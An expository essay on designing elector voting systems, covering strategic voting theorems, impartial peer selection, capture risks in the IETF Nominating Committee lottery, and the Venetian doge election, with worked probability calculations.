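# Designing a voting system built around electors: incentives, capture and who may be chosen

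## What an elector system is and how it can fail

An elector system fills an office by the votes of a small group, the electors, rather than by general election, inheritance or one person's appointment. Electors may be chosen by rank, election, appointment or lot. Some systems require them to choose an outsider, some expect them to choose one of themselves, and some allow either.

Most of the evidence on elector systems comes from four examples. In the papal conclave, Catholic cardinals under eighty meet in seclusion and vote until one person has two-thirds of the votes. The Republic of Venice chose its head of state, the doge, through a chain of committees chosen alternately by lot and by election, and the last committee, of forty-one men, elected him. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the Internet, fills its leading posts through a Nominating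 Committee whose ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers. In the United States, the Electoral College formally elects the president. The states appoint its 538 electors, who nearly always follow their state's popular vote.

The designer of such a system first has to decide who the electors are and whom they answer to. The designer then has to decide whom the electors may choose (in particular, whether they may choose one of themselves), how to count the votes, how many votes a winner needs, and how to protect the electors from bribes and threats. These decisions affect one another. For example, ten electors are easier to isolate than five hundred, but an outsider who does reach the ten has fewer people to bribe.

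### Four failures

Elector systems fail in four ways, and it pays to keep them apart, because a cure for one can make another worse.

The first way an elector system can fail is through strategic voting, in which electors misstate their opinions on the ballot to get a result they like better. Electors are there to give their judgment, and one who votes strategically withholds it.

Capture means that a faction, or an outsider with a hold over some electors, gains enough votes to decide the result. The number needed depends on the quota, which is the number of votes a winner needs. In a body of nine with a quota of five, any five electors who act together can pick the winner. With a quota of six, five electors are too few to do this, but any four can block the election by refusing to vote for the candidate the other five support.

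Blocking leads to deadlock, in which ballots continue and nobody reaches the quota. Ponsatí and Zápal (2025) allow for this in their model of papal elections, where voters cast ballots, "possibly for ever", until one candidate has at least Q votes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Selection of pope offers a study in social choice theory* (2013), the cardinals were deadlocked for 27 months before they chose Peter of Morrone, a hermit in his eighties, in 1294. He became Celestine V, then gave up the papacy to go back to being a hermit.

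Finally, electors can make a poor choice while voting with complete honesty. Sometimes the trouble is their judgment. The classic result here is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 and for which Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) give a full proof. Suppose that one of two candidates really is the better one, that an odd number n of electors vote independently, and that each of them picks the better candidate with the same probability p. Write P(n) for the chance that the majority is right. Adding two electors changes it as follows:

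P(n+2) = P(n) + (2p − 1) · C(n, (n+1)/2) · (p(1 − p))^((n+1)/2)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k electors out of n. Adding two electors changes the result only if the first n split by a single vote and both newcomers vote with the minority. This either corrects a wrong majority or overturns a right one. The correction is more likely exactly when p is above one half, so the sign of 2p − 1 determines whether adding electors helps. With p = 0.6, one elector is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote of forty-one (the size of the last Venetian committee) is right about 90% of the time. With p = 0.4, a majority vote of forty-one is right only about 10% of the time. The theorem also assumes that electors judge independently, so adding more does not help if they all copy the same mistake.

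The counting rule can also cause an elector system to fail. The same notes describe a case from the Roman Senate. A consul had died, perhaps by suicide and perhaps killed by his freedmen, and the senators had to choose whether to acquit the freedmen, banish them or put them to death. Pliny, who was presiding and wanted an acquittal, asked for a plurality vote, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. About a third of the senators supported acquittal, enough for it to come first. But a strong majority preferred banishment to acquittal, and a strong majority also preferred it to death. If every senator voted sincerely, the Senate would acquit the freedmen even though most senators preferred to banish them.

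### A strategic vote, with numbers

The senators who wanted death could have voted for banishment, their second choice, to defeat the acquittal. That would have been a strategic vote, and arguably an improvement.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give a simple example with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. The rule is plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. Voter 1 will vote for a and voter 2 for b. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If voter 3 votes honestly, each candidate gets one vote and a, whom voter 3 likes least, wins on the tie-break. If voter 3 votes for b instead, b wins by two votes to one.

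The tie-break is needed because a lone voter under plurality can gain by switching only if the switch makes or breaks a tie. Moving one vote from c to b leaves a's total unchanged and raises b's by one, so b can at most draw level with a if a was ahead, or pass a if they were tied. Closing a larger gap takes several voters. If seven electors split 3–2–2 between a, b and c, the two who favour c can elect b by four votes to three if both switch, but if only one switches, a and b tie.

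Conitzer and Walsh note that some theorists think democrats should not worry about strategic voting, but they give several reasons to worry. A candidate whom nearly everyone likes can lose because each voter expects the others to think the candidate cannot win. Afterwards nobody can tell how popular the loser really was, which distorts the next election too. Voters who know more about the others' intentions cast more effective ballots, and everybody spends effort on guessing. For a small body of electors, not knowing the loser's real popularity seems to be the most serious of these problems. If the point of having electors is to collect informed opinions, ballots that hide those opinions defeat it even when the winner is acceptable.

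### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by misstating their preferences, whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that hardly any usable voting rule has this property.

The exact statement has three conditions. The rule is deterministic, so the same ballots always yield the same single winner. Each voter may hold and submit any ranking of the candidates. At least three candidates are possible winners, meaning that each would be elected by some set of ballots. Under these conditions, every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

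When only two candidates can win, majority rule gives voters no reason to vote strategically, because voting for the candidate they like less can only help that candidate. Barring some candidates in advance solves the problem only if two remain. Extra rounds or unusual ballots don't help either, because Gibbard's 1973 proof covers all game forms, meaning any procedure without chance in which the participants' moves determine the outcome.

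Reny (2001) proves this in a few pages in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*. In outline, the proof is as follows.

Strategy-proofness first implies monotonicity, meaning that if a wins and voters then change their rankings without moving a below anyone a was above, a still wins. Suppose instead that one voter's change of this kind made b win. If the voter's old ranking put b above a, a voter who honestly held it would gain by submitting the new one. Strategy-proofness rules this out, so the old ranking must put a above b, and therefore the new one does too. But then a voter who honestly holds the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one, which strategy-proofness also rules out. Monotonicity in turn implies unanimity, meaning that a candidate whom everyone ranks first must win.

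Now suppose every voter ranks a first and b last, so that a wins, and b is then raised to the top of each ranking, one voter at a time. Once b is first everywhere it must win, so the win passes from a to b as b overtakes a on the ballot of some pivotal voter, n. Starting from the ballots just before that change, with a first on n's ballot, Reny moves a down everybody else's ranking and checks at each step that a still wins. At one step b might have won instead, but there everyone ranks a third candidate, c, above b. If b won, monotonicity would keep b winning even after every voter moved c to the top, which violates unanimity. So a wins when n ranks a first and everyone else ranks a last, and by monotonicity a wins whenever n ranks a first. The same argument finds such a voter for every candidate. It must be the same voter each time, because two different voters could put different candidates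 first, and both candidates would have to win.

The theorem establishes only that some voter can gain by lying in some situation, not how often such situations arise. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that with three candidates and random rankings, a random misreport by a random voter has a non-negligible probability of benefiting that voter, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or close to having only two possible winners.

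Another hope is that voters may find it hard to work out a lie that benefits them. Conitzer and Walsh review a large literature on this problem, which is NP-hard for some voting rules, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. One such rule is the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round. But this gives a body of electors little protection, because four serious candidates can be ranked in only 24 ways, and an elector who can guess the other ballots can try them all.

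The condition on rankings allows a more substantial exception. If the candidates can be placed on a line, say from left to right, and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite on either side, then choosing the median voter's favourite is strategy-proof. But Conitzer and Walsh point out that a designer cannot make electors' preferences fit on a line when they do not.

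### What chance adds

The remaining condition is that the rule be deterministic. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) examines what happens without it. In that setting, the ballots determine only each candidate's probability of winning, and a random draw then picks the winner.

Voters now compare lotteries, and a voter's ranking of the candidates does not always determine which lottery they prefer. Someone who likes a best, then b, then c might value them at 3, 2 and 0. They would then rather have b for certain than a coin toss between a and c, which is worth 1.5 on average. With values of 3, 1 and 0, they would prefer the toss. Gibbard therefore counts a rule as strategy-proof only if ranking the candidates honestly gives the voter the highest expected value under every set of values that fits their ranking.

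Strategy-proof rules of this kind do exist, and he describes some simple ones. One is to draw a ballot at random and elect the candidate ranked first on it. Another is to draw two candidates at random and elect the one that a majority of the ballots ranks higher. Under this second rule, a lie changes the result only if the voter has ranked the two finalists in the wrong order, and the change is then worse for that voter. A third is to toss a coin to decide which of these two rules to use.

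Gibbard's theorem is that nothing much better is available. Every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over two kinds of rule: unilateral ones, in which a single voter's ballot has all the influence, and what he calls duple ones, in which only two fixed candidates can win. If the rule must also never elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other one, then with three or more candidates only the hat with the ballots in it survives, possibly with unequal chances for the voters. (Drawing two names can fail that test, since both may be candidates whom everybody ranks below a third.)

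Gibbard thought such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. Conitzer and Walsh find some of them "perhaps not entirely unreasonable". This milder view looks defensible for a small body of qualified electors, because drawing one ballot amounts to letting one elector, picked by lot after everyone has voted, make the appointment. But drawing one ballot gives up the pooling of judgments that made forty-one electors better than one in the jury theorem.

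### When the electors are also candidates

So far the voters and candidates have been separate groups. In a conclave, a faculty that elects its dean, or a committee that picks its own chair, they are mostly the same people. *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) surveys what happens when the competitors for a prize also decide who gets it.

Their opening example has three people, a, b and c, and one prize. Each may nominate one or more of the others, though not themselves. The most nominations win, and a random draw breaks ties. As printed, the ballots do not add up to the tie that Olckers and Walsh describe, because c nominates only a. They do add up if c nominates b as well:

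| Ballots | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a names b and c; b names c; c names a and b | 1 | 2 | 2 | b or c, by a fair draw |
| the same, except that c names only a | 1 | 1 | 2 | c wins |

Candidate c goes from an even chance to a certain win by leaving b off the ballot. A ban on self-votes does not prevent this, because c gains by withholding support from the closest rival. An elector in c's position may do this even while believing that b deserves the prize.

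The temptation to lie is stronger here than in the earlier examples, since few electors care as much about which of two colleagues gets an office as about getting it themselves. It is also predictable, because the designer knows in advance that nearly every elector wants the office and can design the rules with that in mind. In an ordinary election, the designer doesn't know which lie will suit which voter and has to guard against every possible ranking.

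Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, do exactly this. In their model each member of a group nominates one other member, and a rule φ turns the nominations into a winner. Write xᵢ for the ballot of elector i and x₋ᵢ for everyone else's ballots. The rule is impartial if, for every elector i, every pair of ballots xᵢ and x′ᵢ that i might cast, and every x₋ᵢ,

φ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = i if and only if φ(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = i.

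Once the others have voted, i's ballot cannot change whether i wins, though it may change which of the others wins.

Plurality fails this test even though nobody can vote for themselves. Suppose three electors, a, b and c, have one vote each and ties are broken alphabetically. Elector b names c, and c names a. If elector a thinks c is best and names c, c wins by two votes to one. If elector a names b instead, everyone has one vote and a wins the tie. Holzman and Moulin show that plurality fails however ties are broken. Some other rules pass the test, but they have other drawbacks.

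Holzman and Moulin assume that each elector's only selfish interest is in whether he or she wins the prize. Olckers and Walsh note that impartiality and strategy-proofness are equivalent under this assumption, because electors whose ballots cannot affect whether they win can never gain by misstating them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, because it requires that voters might hold any ranking of the outcomes, and these electors distinguish only between winning and someone else winning.

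Without that assumption, a rule can satisfy either impartiality or strategy-proofness without the other. Conitzer and Walsh's three-voter election is trivially impartial because none of the voters is a candidate, yet voter 3 still gains by voting dishonestly. Under a dictator who may name himself, nobody ever gains by lying, but the rule is not impartial because the dictator's own ballot decides whether he wins. For any rule other than dictatorship, though, strategy-proofness is much more demanding, because it has to hold for electors with friends, enemies, factions and views about policy, while impartiality deals only with personal ambition. In *Impartial Peer Evaluation*, Moulin acknowledges that removing all partiality from the judgment of peers is impossible, and cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as the formal reason.

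Even if electors care only about being chosen themselves, impartiality does not guarantee a good result. An elector whose ballot cannot affect their own chances has no reason to lie, but no reason to tell the truth either. Olckers and Walsh observe that every ballot is then equally good for the person who casts it, so a bad result can stand because nobody gains by changing their vote.

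## Drawing electors by lot: the chance that a faction takes control

Whoever appoints the electors has a large say in who wins. If electors instead hold their seats by rank or for life, anyone who wants to buy their votes knows years ahead whom to approach. Drawing electors by lot deals with both problems, because nobody chooses them and nobody knows who they will be until the draw.

If a society of 20 members draws five by lot to choose its president, with a quota of three, a briber who waits for the draw needs to buy three people. A briber who has to pay before the draw must buy ten members for an even chance of holding three of the five seats, and eighteen to be certain of it, because with seventeen the draw could still include all three honest members. This protection ends once the names are announced, which is one reason for drawing lots repeatedly, as Venice did.

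Drawing electors by lot does not control who enters the pool, so a faction that cannot rig the draw can still fill the pool with its own people. Its chance of taking control then depends on their share of the pool.

### A faction of eight among twenty

Suppose eight of the society's 20 members form a faction. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible sets of five electors, all equally likely. The number with exactly k faction members is C(8, k) · C(12, 5 − k), so for k = 3 it is 56 × 66 = 3,696.

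| Faction members among the five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sets of electors | 792 | 3,960 | 6,160 | 3,696 | 840 | 56 |

With a quota of three, the faction can choose the president whenever it holds three or more seats, which happens in 4,592 draws out of 15,504, or 29.6%. With a quota of four, it can do so in 896 draws, or 5.8%. But two faction members can then block everybody else, because the other three electors fall short of four votes. The faction holds at least two seats in 10,752 draws, or 69.4%. A higher quota makes capture rarer and blocking more common. A later section covers how to set the quota.

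If the five electors were instead chosen by majority vote and both sides voted as blocs, the twelve members outside the faction would fill every seat. Under the lot, they hold a majority of the electors in only 70.4% of draws. A lot therefore gives a minority faction some chance of control it would not otherwise have, and makes a majority faction's control uncertain. This should appeal more to a designer who mainly fears a dominant party than to one who mainly fears a determined minority.

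Drawing more electors lowers the minority's chance of a majority, because a larger sample tends to resemble the pool more closely. If the society draws nine electors with a quota of five, the faction of eight gets a majority in 20.5% of draws.

### How the IETF draws its committee

The IETF chooses electors by lot, and has published both its rules and its calculations. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, RFC 8713) is one of the numbered documents, called RFCs, in which the IETF publishes its standards and the rules by which it runs itself. It describes how the Nominating Committee works. Each year the committee proposes one person for each open leadership post. According to the IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027*, the current committee must propose people for fourteen posts: seven on the Internet Engineering Steering Group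 (IESG), which manages the standards work, six on the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), and one trusteeship.

The ten voting members may not take the posts they are filling, and people already serving on the leadership bodies may not volunteer for the committee. Others qualify by any one of three paths, which Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (RFC 9389), set out:

- registering for and attending three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online
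- chairing a working group, or serving as its secretary, in the past three years
- appearing as a listed author or editor of at least two IETF RFCs in the past five years

According to btw.media's *the nomcom lottery and the insider pool*, a member of the clergy drew names on slips of paper for three years in the mid-1990s, and the chair's spouse did it the next year. Today the chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers and announces in advance a public source of random numbers that have not yet been generated. For July 2026, the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) named four lotteries, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia.

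After the lotteries, the chair joins the winning numbers into one string, adds a counter, and runs the whole string through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a number that looks random. The chair divides that number by the count of names left, and the remainder picks the next name. The counter goes up by one after each pick. This produces an ordered list that anyone can check using the volunteer list and the lottery results.

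The volunteer list has to be final before the lotteries happen. Otherwise, as Ekr (2023) describes in *On 3797 alternatives*, an IETF mailing-list exchange about the method, ten accomplices could volunteer and wait for the random numbers. They could then work out which committee each combination of withdrawals would produce, and withdraw whichever names suit them. Each of the ten can stay or go, so they choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 committees. If these behaved like independent draws, a committee with a one-in-a-thousand chance would turn up among them about 64% of the time. In 2025, after participants commented on the timing, the chair moved every lottery date to after the deadline for challenging the list, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*. Eastlake (2024) proposed an update to the selection method in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random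 Selection*, but the proposal has since expired without adoption.

### Capture without an employer limit

Duke's threat is an organisation, or several acting together, that sends in enough volunteers to win a majority of the ten seats. Let L be the number of legitimate volunteers and A the number of attackers. If the draw is a plain one, the chance of capture is

P = Σ C(A, i) · C(L, 10 − i) / C(L + A, 10), summed over i = 6 to 10.

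The count is the same as in the society of 20, with six of ten seats needed. For L = 300, Duke finds that the chance passes 50% at A = 365.

That is 55% of the pool. The text accompanying the calculation gives the requirement as "roughly 60%", but the calculated figure is the one to trust. The difference matters a little, since an attacker with 60% of the pool would succeed about 63% of the time. An attacker needs more than half the pool for an even chance because five of the ten seats are not a majority.

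Six seats may not be enough for control, because the committee's chair sets the voting rule. Duke notes that seven members make a quorum, so seven who work together can almost certainly get their way. To have an even chance of getting seven seats, the attacker needs about 65% of the pool, or about 550 volunteers if there are 300 others.

The quorum also makes blocking easier, because if four members stay away, the remaining six cannot vote on a candidate. In a plain draw, a faction with a quarter of the pool gets six or more seats about 2% of the time, but four or more about 22% of the time.

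### Two seats per employer

The IETF draws electors by lot but selects no more than two with the same primary affiliation. The chair goes down the ordered list and skips any volunteer who has the same primary affiliation as two people already selected.

The committee originally had no such limit. Eastlake (2022), a former chair of the committee, recalls in *Discussion of draft-ietf-elegy-rfc8989bis and IETF 115* that in some years three voting members had the same sponsor, and that most people agreed this looked terrible. In the same exchange, Brian Carpenter remembers a stronger reason for the limit, a well-founded fear that companies would push large numbers of employees to volunteer.

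The limit changed the outcome of the 2026 draw. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026) records that there were 168 volunteers and that four of the first ten names on the list belonged to employees of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The chair seated two of them and skipped three Huawei employees in all, reaching the thirteenth name before the ten seats were filled. Without the limit, Huawei employees would have held four seats, enough to deny a quorum, though nothing suggests that they would have acted together.

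At most two people from any organisation can sit, so an attacker needs three colluding organisations to win six seats. Duke assumes that the three organisations supply equal numbers of volunteers and face 300 legitimate volunteers, all from different organisations. On those assumptions, Duke calculates that the attackers need 771 volunteers, or 257 from each organisation, for an even chance of winning the six seats.

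That figure does not follow from Duke's own formula, which counts the permitted committees with N attackers, for every N from 0 to 6, and divides the number with six by the total. With B = 257, each organisation can supply a pair in C(257, 2) = 32,896 ways. Committees with six attackers therefore number

C(300, 4) · 32,896³,

and committees with five attackers, where one of the three organisations supplies a single member, number

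C(300, 5) · 3 · 32,896² · 257.

Dividing the second number by the first gives (296/5) · (771/32,896), or about 1.39. More permitted committees therefore have five attackers than six, so the chance of capture must be below 50%. When committees with four or fewer attackers are also counted, the chance is about 29%. Under this formula, a 50% chance of capture requires about 1,450 attackers.

The formula also treats every permitted committee as equally likely, which is not true of the IETF's draw. The IETF goes down a random list and skips anyone who would put a firm over its limit. Suppose five people volunteer for two seats, three of them from one firm, and each firm may hold only one seat. Six of the seven permitted pairs include someone from the firm, so the formula gives it a seat with probability 6/7, or 86%. In the IETF's draw, the firm misses out only if both independents come first,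 which has probability 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10, so it gets a seat 90% of the time. The results differ because when the first two names both come from the firm, the chair keeps the first and replaces only the second, whereas counting all permitted pairs equally corresponds to discarding both and starting again.

The attackers capture six seats on the real committee exactly when all three organisations have at least two names on the list before the fifth independent name. The committee then consists of their six people and four independents. Otherwise, the fifth independent takes a seat and the attackers get at most five.

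In a large pool one can treat the names as arriving at random moments, with independents coming at an average rate of one per unit of time and each organisation's people at a rate r = B/300. The chance that an organisation has fewer than two names by time u is then e^(−ru)(1 + ru). The fifth independent arrives at a random time u with density u⁴e^(−u)/24, so

P(capture) = ∫ [1 − e^(−ru)(1 + ru)]³ · u⁴e^(−u)/24 du, over u from 0 to infinity.

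At B = 257 this comes to about 67%. It comes to 50% at B = 191, which makes 573 attackers in all.

| How the chair applies the limit | Chance of capture with 771 attackers against 300 | Attackers needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 88% | 365 |
| Skips down the list, as RFC 8713 requires | 67% | about 570 |
| Makes every permitted committee equally likely | 29% | about 1,450 |

So the limit helps, but by less than Duke's figure implies. The chair could strengthen it by discarding any draw in which three of the ten names came from one employer, and continuing the same calculation until a permitted ten appeared. With 771 attackers against 300, about one draw in thirteen would pass, so a computer would find a permitted ten quickly, and anyone could still check the result. However, honest employees of large companies would find it even harder to get a seat.

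A limit on seats per sponsor already puts people who share a sponsor with many others in the pool at a disadvantage. In Eastlake's example, 25 people in a pool of 100 share a sponsor. If the other 75 all come from different organisations, each of the 25 has about a 7% chance of a seat and each of the others about 11%. Eastlake calls the limit a necessary unfairness.

Actual pools are smaller than Duke's 300. The IETF had 160 volunteers in 2024 (*NomCom 2023 Final Announcement of Eligible Volunteers*, 2024), 192 in 2025 and 168 in 2026. An attacker facing 168 legitimate volunteers needs about 205 people if the employer limit can be evaded, and about 320 if it holds.

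The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) also lists affiliations, so the largest groups' chances can be estimated. Of the 192 volunteers, 30 were from Huawei, 20 from Cisco and 15 from Nokia, a total of 65. A plain draw would have given a bloc of all three at least six seats about 8% of the time. The limit reduces that chance to below 2%.

### Cheap volunteers

All of this takes the number of attackers as given. How hard it is to make an attacker eligible depends on the entry rules, which became much looser after the pandemic. The IETF held six fully online meetings in a row in 2020 and 2021, which would have left nobody eligible under the old attendance rule. Online attendance now counts, and logging in to a single session counts as attending a meeting.

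According to Duke, volunteers once had to make three trips of about five days each to qualify, but now need as few as three log-ins over at least eight months, at no financial cost. This makes it easier for a faction to qualify its own members, but Duke argues that looser rules also bring in more honest volunteers, each of whom makes capture harder.

A larger pool of honest volunteers makes capture harder, but the fall in the cost of qualifying has a larger effect. An attacker without an employer limit needs about 1.2 fake volunteers for every honest one, so doubling the honest pool doubles the number of fakes needed. That would offset a halving of the cost of each fake, but not a fall from three international trips to three log-ins, and the pool has not come near doubling in the last three years. The committee's main protection now is the chance that somebody notices an attack.

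The employer limit is also easier to evade than it looks, because the IETF does not routinely check affiliations. Eastlake imagines a patriotic country whose technical university urges its students to register for IETF meetings and help the country's companies. Each student claims to be a one-person consulting firm, perhaps with a small contract to make it true. Because no two students share an employer, the attacker needs 55% of the pool, just as it would without the limit. Duke replied that the students' real affiliation would be the university. Eastlake asked whether anyone could prove it, especially if the attacker hired unemployed people as contractors.

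One person can also try this alone. Duke warns that under the online rules, someone could register under several identities for a year and serve under whichever one the lot picked. This leaves less to detect because it needs no conspiracy. A security reviewer on an IETF mailing list wanted extra identity checks and argued that using a pseudonym should disqualify a volunteer.

Both attacks rely on the attendance path. The other two paths require work that other people have to accept, such as running a working group or getting two RFCs published, and it is hard to see how anyone could fake that two hundred times. An entry test resists capture best when honest participants pass it through their ordinary work and impostors have to spend a lot of money or effort. Attending in person was a crude test of this kind, since travel was costly for everybody, but attending online hardly is one.

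### Noticing an attack, and stopping it

An attacker who needs a couple of hundred new volunteers has to produce them within a year or so. Duke therefore lists warning signs: a sudden surge in volunteers, especially people nobody in the community recognises, and attendees who log in to a session and leave at once. The chair publishes names and affiliations, so anyone can look for suspicious volunteers. The community also has at least a week to challenge the results of the draw.

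Eastlake read a draft of these rules and asked who was supposed to notice a surge and what the leadership could do about it. Under the published version, anyone with concerns should take them to the IESG. The draft also claimed that a larger honest pool made an attack easier to detect. Eastlake pointed out that a larger pool gives the attackers more people to hide among, and Duke agreed and removed the claim. In the exchange with Ekr, another participant recalled that a meeting in London had judged that watching the growth of the eligible pool was good enough.

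Checking the list is useful even when nobody is cheating. In 2024 a software fault marked people as volunteers when they had not volunteered, and the organisers removed them in June, about a month before the draw.

If attackers get seats, the committee can recall a member, but this works better against a lone troublemaker than against a faction. Recall needs the agreement of a quorum of 75% of the whole committee, including members who do not vote on candidates. In a committee of the minimum size, fourteen, that means eleven people, so four attackers who stick together can block the recall of any one of them.

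The stronger safeguard is that other bodies must confirm the committee's candidates. The IAB confirms candidates for the IESG, and the board of the Internet Society, a separate nonprofit, confirms candidates for the IAB. Either body can reject any or all of the names, and the committee must then choose others. Duke counts on these bodies to reject a captured committee's candidates.

A confirming body can refuse a captured committee's candidates but cannot put forward its own, so a faction that kept proposing its friends could leave posts unfilled. This deadlock is usually better than letting the faction fill them. Only about half of the seats on the IESG and the IAB come up each year, so a faction that wanted to replace everybody would have to capture two committees in a row. With an even chance of capturing each committee, it would capture both one time in four. The IAB is the weak point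 because any members a captured committee placed there would help to confirm the next year's IESG. The Internet Society's check on the IAB therefore matters most.

### Who gets into the pool

A committee drawn by lot resembles its pool on average, so any skew in the pool carries over to the committee, even if no attacker has touched the pool. An article in the trade publication btw.media grants that nobody can rig the IETF's draw, but argues that the pool is skewed before the draw. Qualifying through meeting attendance, a working-group post or RFC authorship takes time, and employers pay for much of it. In a 2021 survey of the IETF community cited in the article, 30% of respondents said their job required them to take part and 48% said their job allowed it. Those who qualify must then volunteer for months of confidential work, and people who already know the leaders are more likely to feel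 able to judge them.

The two-per-employer limit keeps one company from filling the committee, but it doesn't help a capable engineer who has no employer willing to pay for the hours. "Employer" is also not always easy to define. btw.media reports that in 2025 the chair treated subsidiaries as sharing the parent company's affiliation, and found it difficult to assess entries such as "independent" or blank ones.

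Eastlake argues that the pool should lean towards people who know the IETF's leaders and procedures, because electors have to judge people's fitness for particular jobs. It should also bring in a fair number of new people each year. Each volunteer should have less than a 10% chance of a seat, so that nobody feels entitled to one. With ten seats, the pool would need more than 100 people, and Eastlake sees no need for more than 200. The pools of the last three years fall inside this range. Eastlake thinks the committee worked well in its early days with only 50 or 60 volunteers, but outsiders could easily outnumber a pool of that size. About 75 of them would have an even chance of capturing the committee if they got round the employer limit.

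The article proposes that the IETF pay for people's time as well as their travel, publish the overall make-up of the pool, and open further ways of qualifying. It does not propose replacing the lottery or reserving seats for particular groups. Paying for time looks safest, because it lowers the cost for people who do real work without making the test any easier. Further ways of qualifying are riskier, because any that were as easy as logging in would also admit the students from Eastlake's imaginary university. Reviewing drafts and testing implementations would probably be safe to count, since other participants can see whether the work was good.

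## Alternating lot and election: how Venice chose its doge

A public draw protects electors only until their names are announced. Venice therefore chose one committee after another, so that nobody could tell who would elect the doge until shortly before the vote. It used the same ten rounds, with minor changes, from 1268 until the Republic fell in 1797. The rounds began with the members of the Great Council aged thirty or over. The council was an assembly of noblemen that had about 480 members in 1268 and later more than 2,000.

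| Round | Who acted | Method | Result | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great Council | lot | 30 men | – |
| 2 | the 30 | lot | 9 | – |
| 3 | the 9 | election | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | the 40 | lot | 12 | – |
| 5 | the 12 | election | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | the 25 | lot | 9 | – |
| 7 | the 9 | election | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | the 45 | lot | 11 | – |
| 9 | the 11 | election | 41 | 9 of 11 |
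| 10 | the 41 | election | the doge | 25 of 41 |

No two members of a family could sit on the same committee. According to *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018), a nominee's relatives could not vote on him either.

In the first such election, as Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* describes it, officials hid slips of parchment marked "Lector" in some of the wax balls, and each man whose ball held a slip joined the next committee. The account gives eight approvals out of twelve for the fifth round, while modern tables give nine.

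Nine fits the pattern better. Mowbray and Gollmann point out in *Electing the Doge of Venice* that every threshold before the last round is three-quarters of the committee, rounded up. This stops three smaller factions from together outvoting the largest one. If three factions hold three-quarters of the votes between them, at least one holds a quarter or more, and all the other voters combined hold at most a quarter. No faction outside the three can therefore be bigger than the largest of them.

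### Two factions and 480 voters

Mowbray and Gollmann model the election with 480 voters in two factions, each with its own candidate, and nobody changes sides. When a committee elects the next committee, a faction with enough approvals fills as many places as it can with its own members. If neither faction has enough, they share the places in proportion to their numbers, with fractions settled at random. In the last round, the faction with a majority of the forty-one wins. They leave out the family rule because they had no data on family sizes.

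For a round decided by lot, suppose that a committee of c men contains j members of a faction with probability pⱼ, and that the lot picks c′ of them. The chance that exactly i of those picked belong to the faction is

p′ᵢ = Σ pⱼ · C(j, i) · C(c − j, c′ − i) / C(c, c′), summed over j.

Take the eighth round, and suppose that the minority had four of the nine men who acted in the seventh. Neither side had seven approvals, so the nine split the 45 places 20 to 25. The lot now picks 11 of the 45. Since j is certainly 20, the sum has a single term, and the chance that the minority gets six of the eleven is

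C(20, 6) · C(25, 5) / C(45, 11) = 38,760 × 53,130 / 10,150,595,910 = 20.3%.

The other cases work the same way:

| Minority members among the 11 | Chance | Seats they then get among the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4.5% | none |
| 3–5 | 62.1% | 11 to 19 |
| 6 | 20.3% | 22 or 23 |
| 7–8 | 12.5% | 26 to 30 |
| 9–11 | 0.5% | all 41 |

In the model, the minority wins if it has six or more of the eleven, which happens 33.3% of the time. If the nine had chosen the doge by majority vote, the minority would certainly have lost.

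The real quota in the last round was 25, however, so a faction with 22 or 23 of the forty-one electors would still have had to win over some opponents. Much of what the model counts as a minority victory was therefore only a strong bargaining position. With a quota of 25, the minority controls the result only 13.1% of the time.

(Mowbray and Gollmann's printed formula for the election rounds contains slips, but reworking the rounds from their stated assumptions gives the same values as theirs.)

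Running the whole chain for 480 voters gives the minority these chances:

| Minority's size | Chance that its candidate becomes doge | Chance that the factions have to bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (10%) | 1.2% | 5% |
| 96 (20%) | 7.2% | 26% |
| 144 (30%) | 18.5% | 53% |
| 192 (40%) | 33.3% | 75% |

Both columns depend on the nine men chosen by lot in the second round. If either faction has seven of them and at least 43 members overall, it can fill the committee of forty with its own people and control every later round. If the minority has between three and six of the nine, neither side can act alone and the two must bargain. This becomes more likely than not once the minority has 138 supporters, about 29% of the voters. The figure counts only the draws that force the factions to bargain, so it does not depend on how they compromise. After such a draw, a dissatisfied faction could have held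 up the election for as long as it liked, although Mowbray and Gollmann say that no election of a doge ever stalled.

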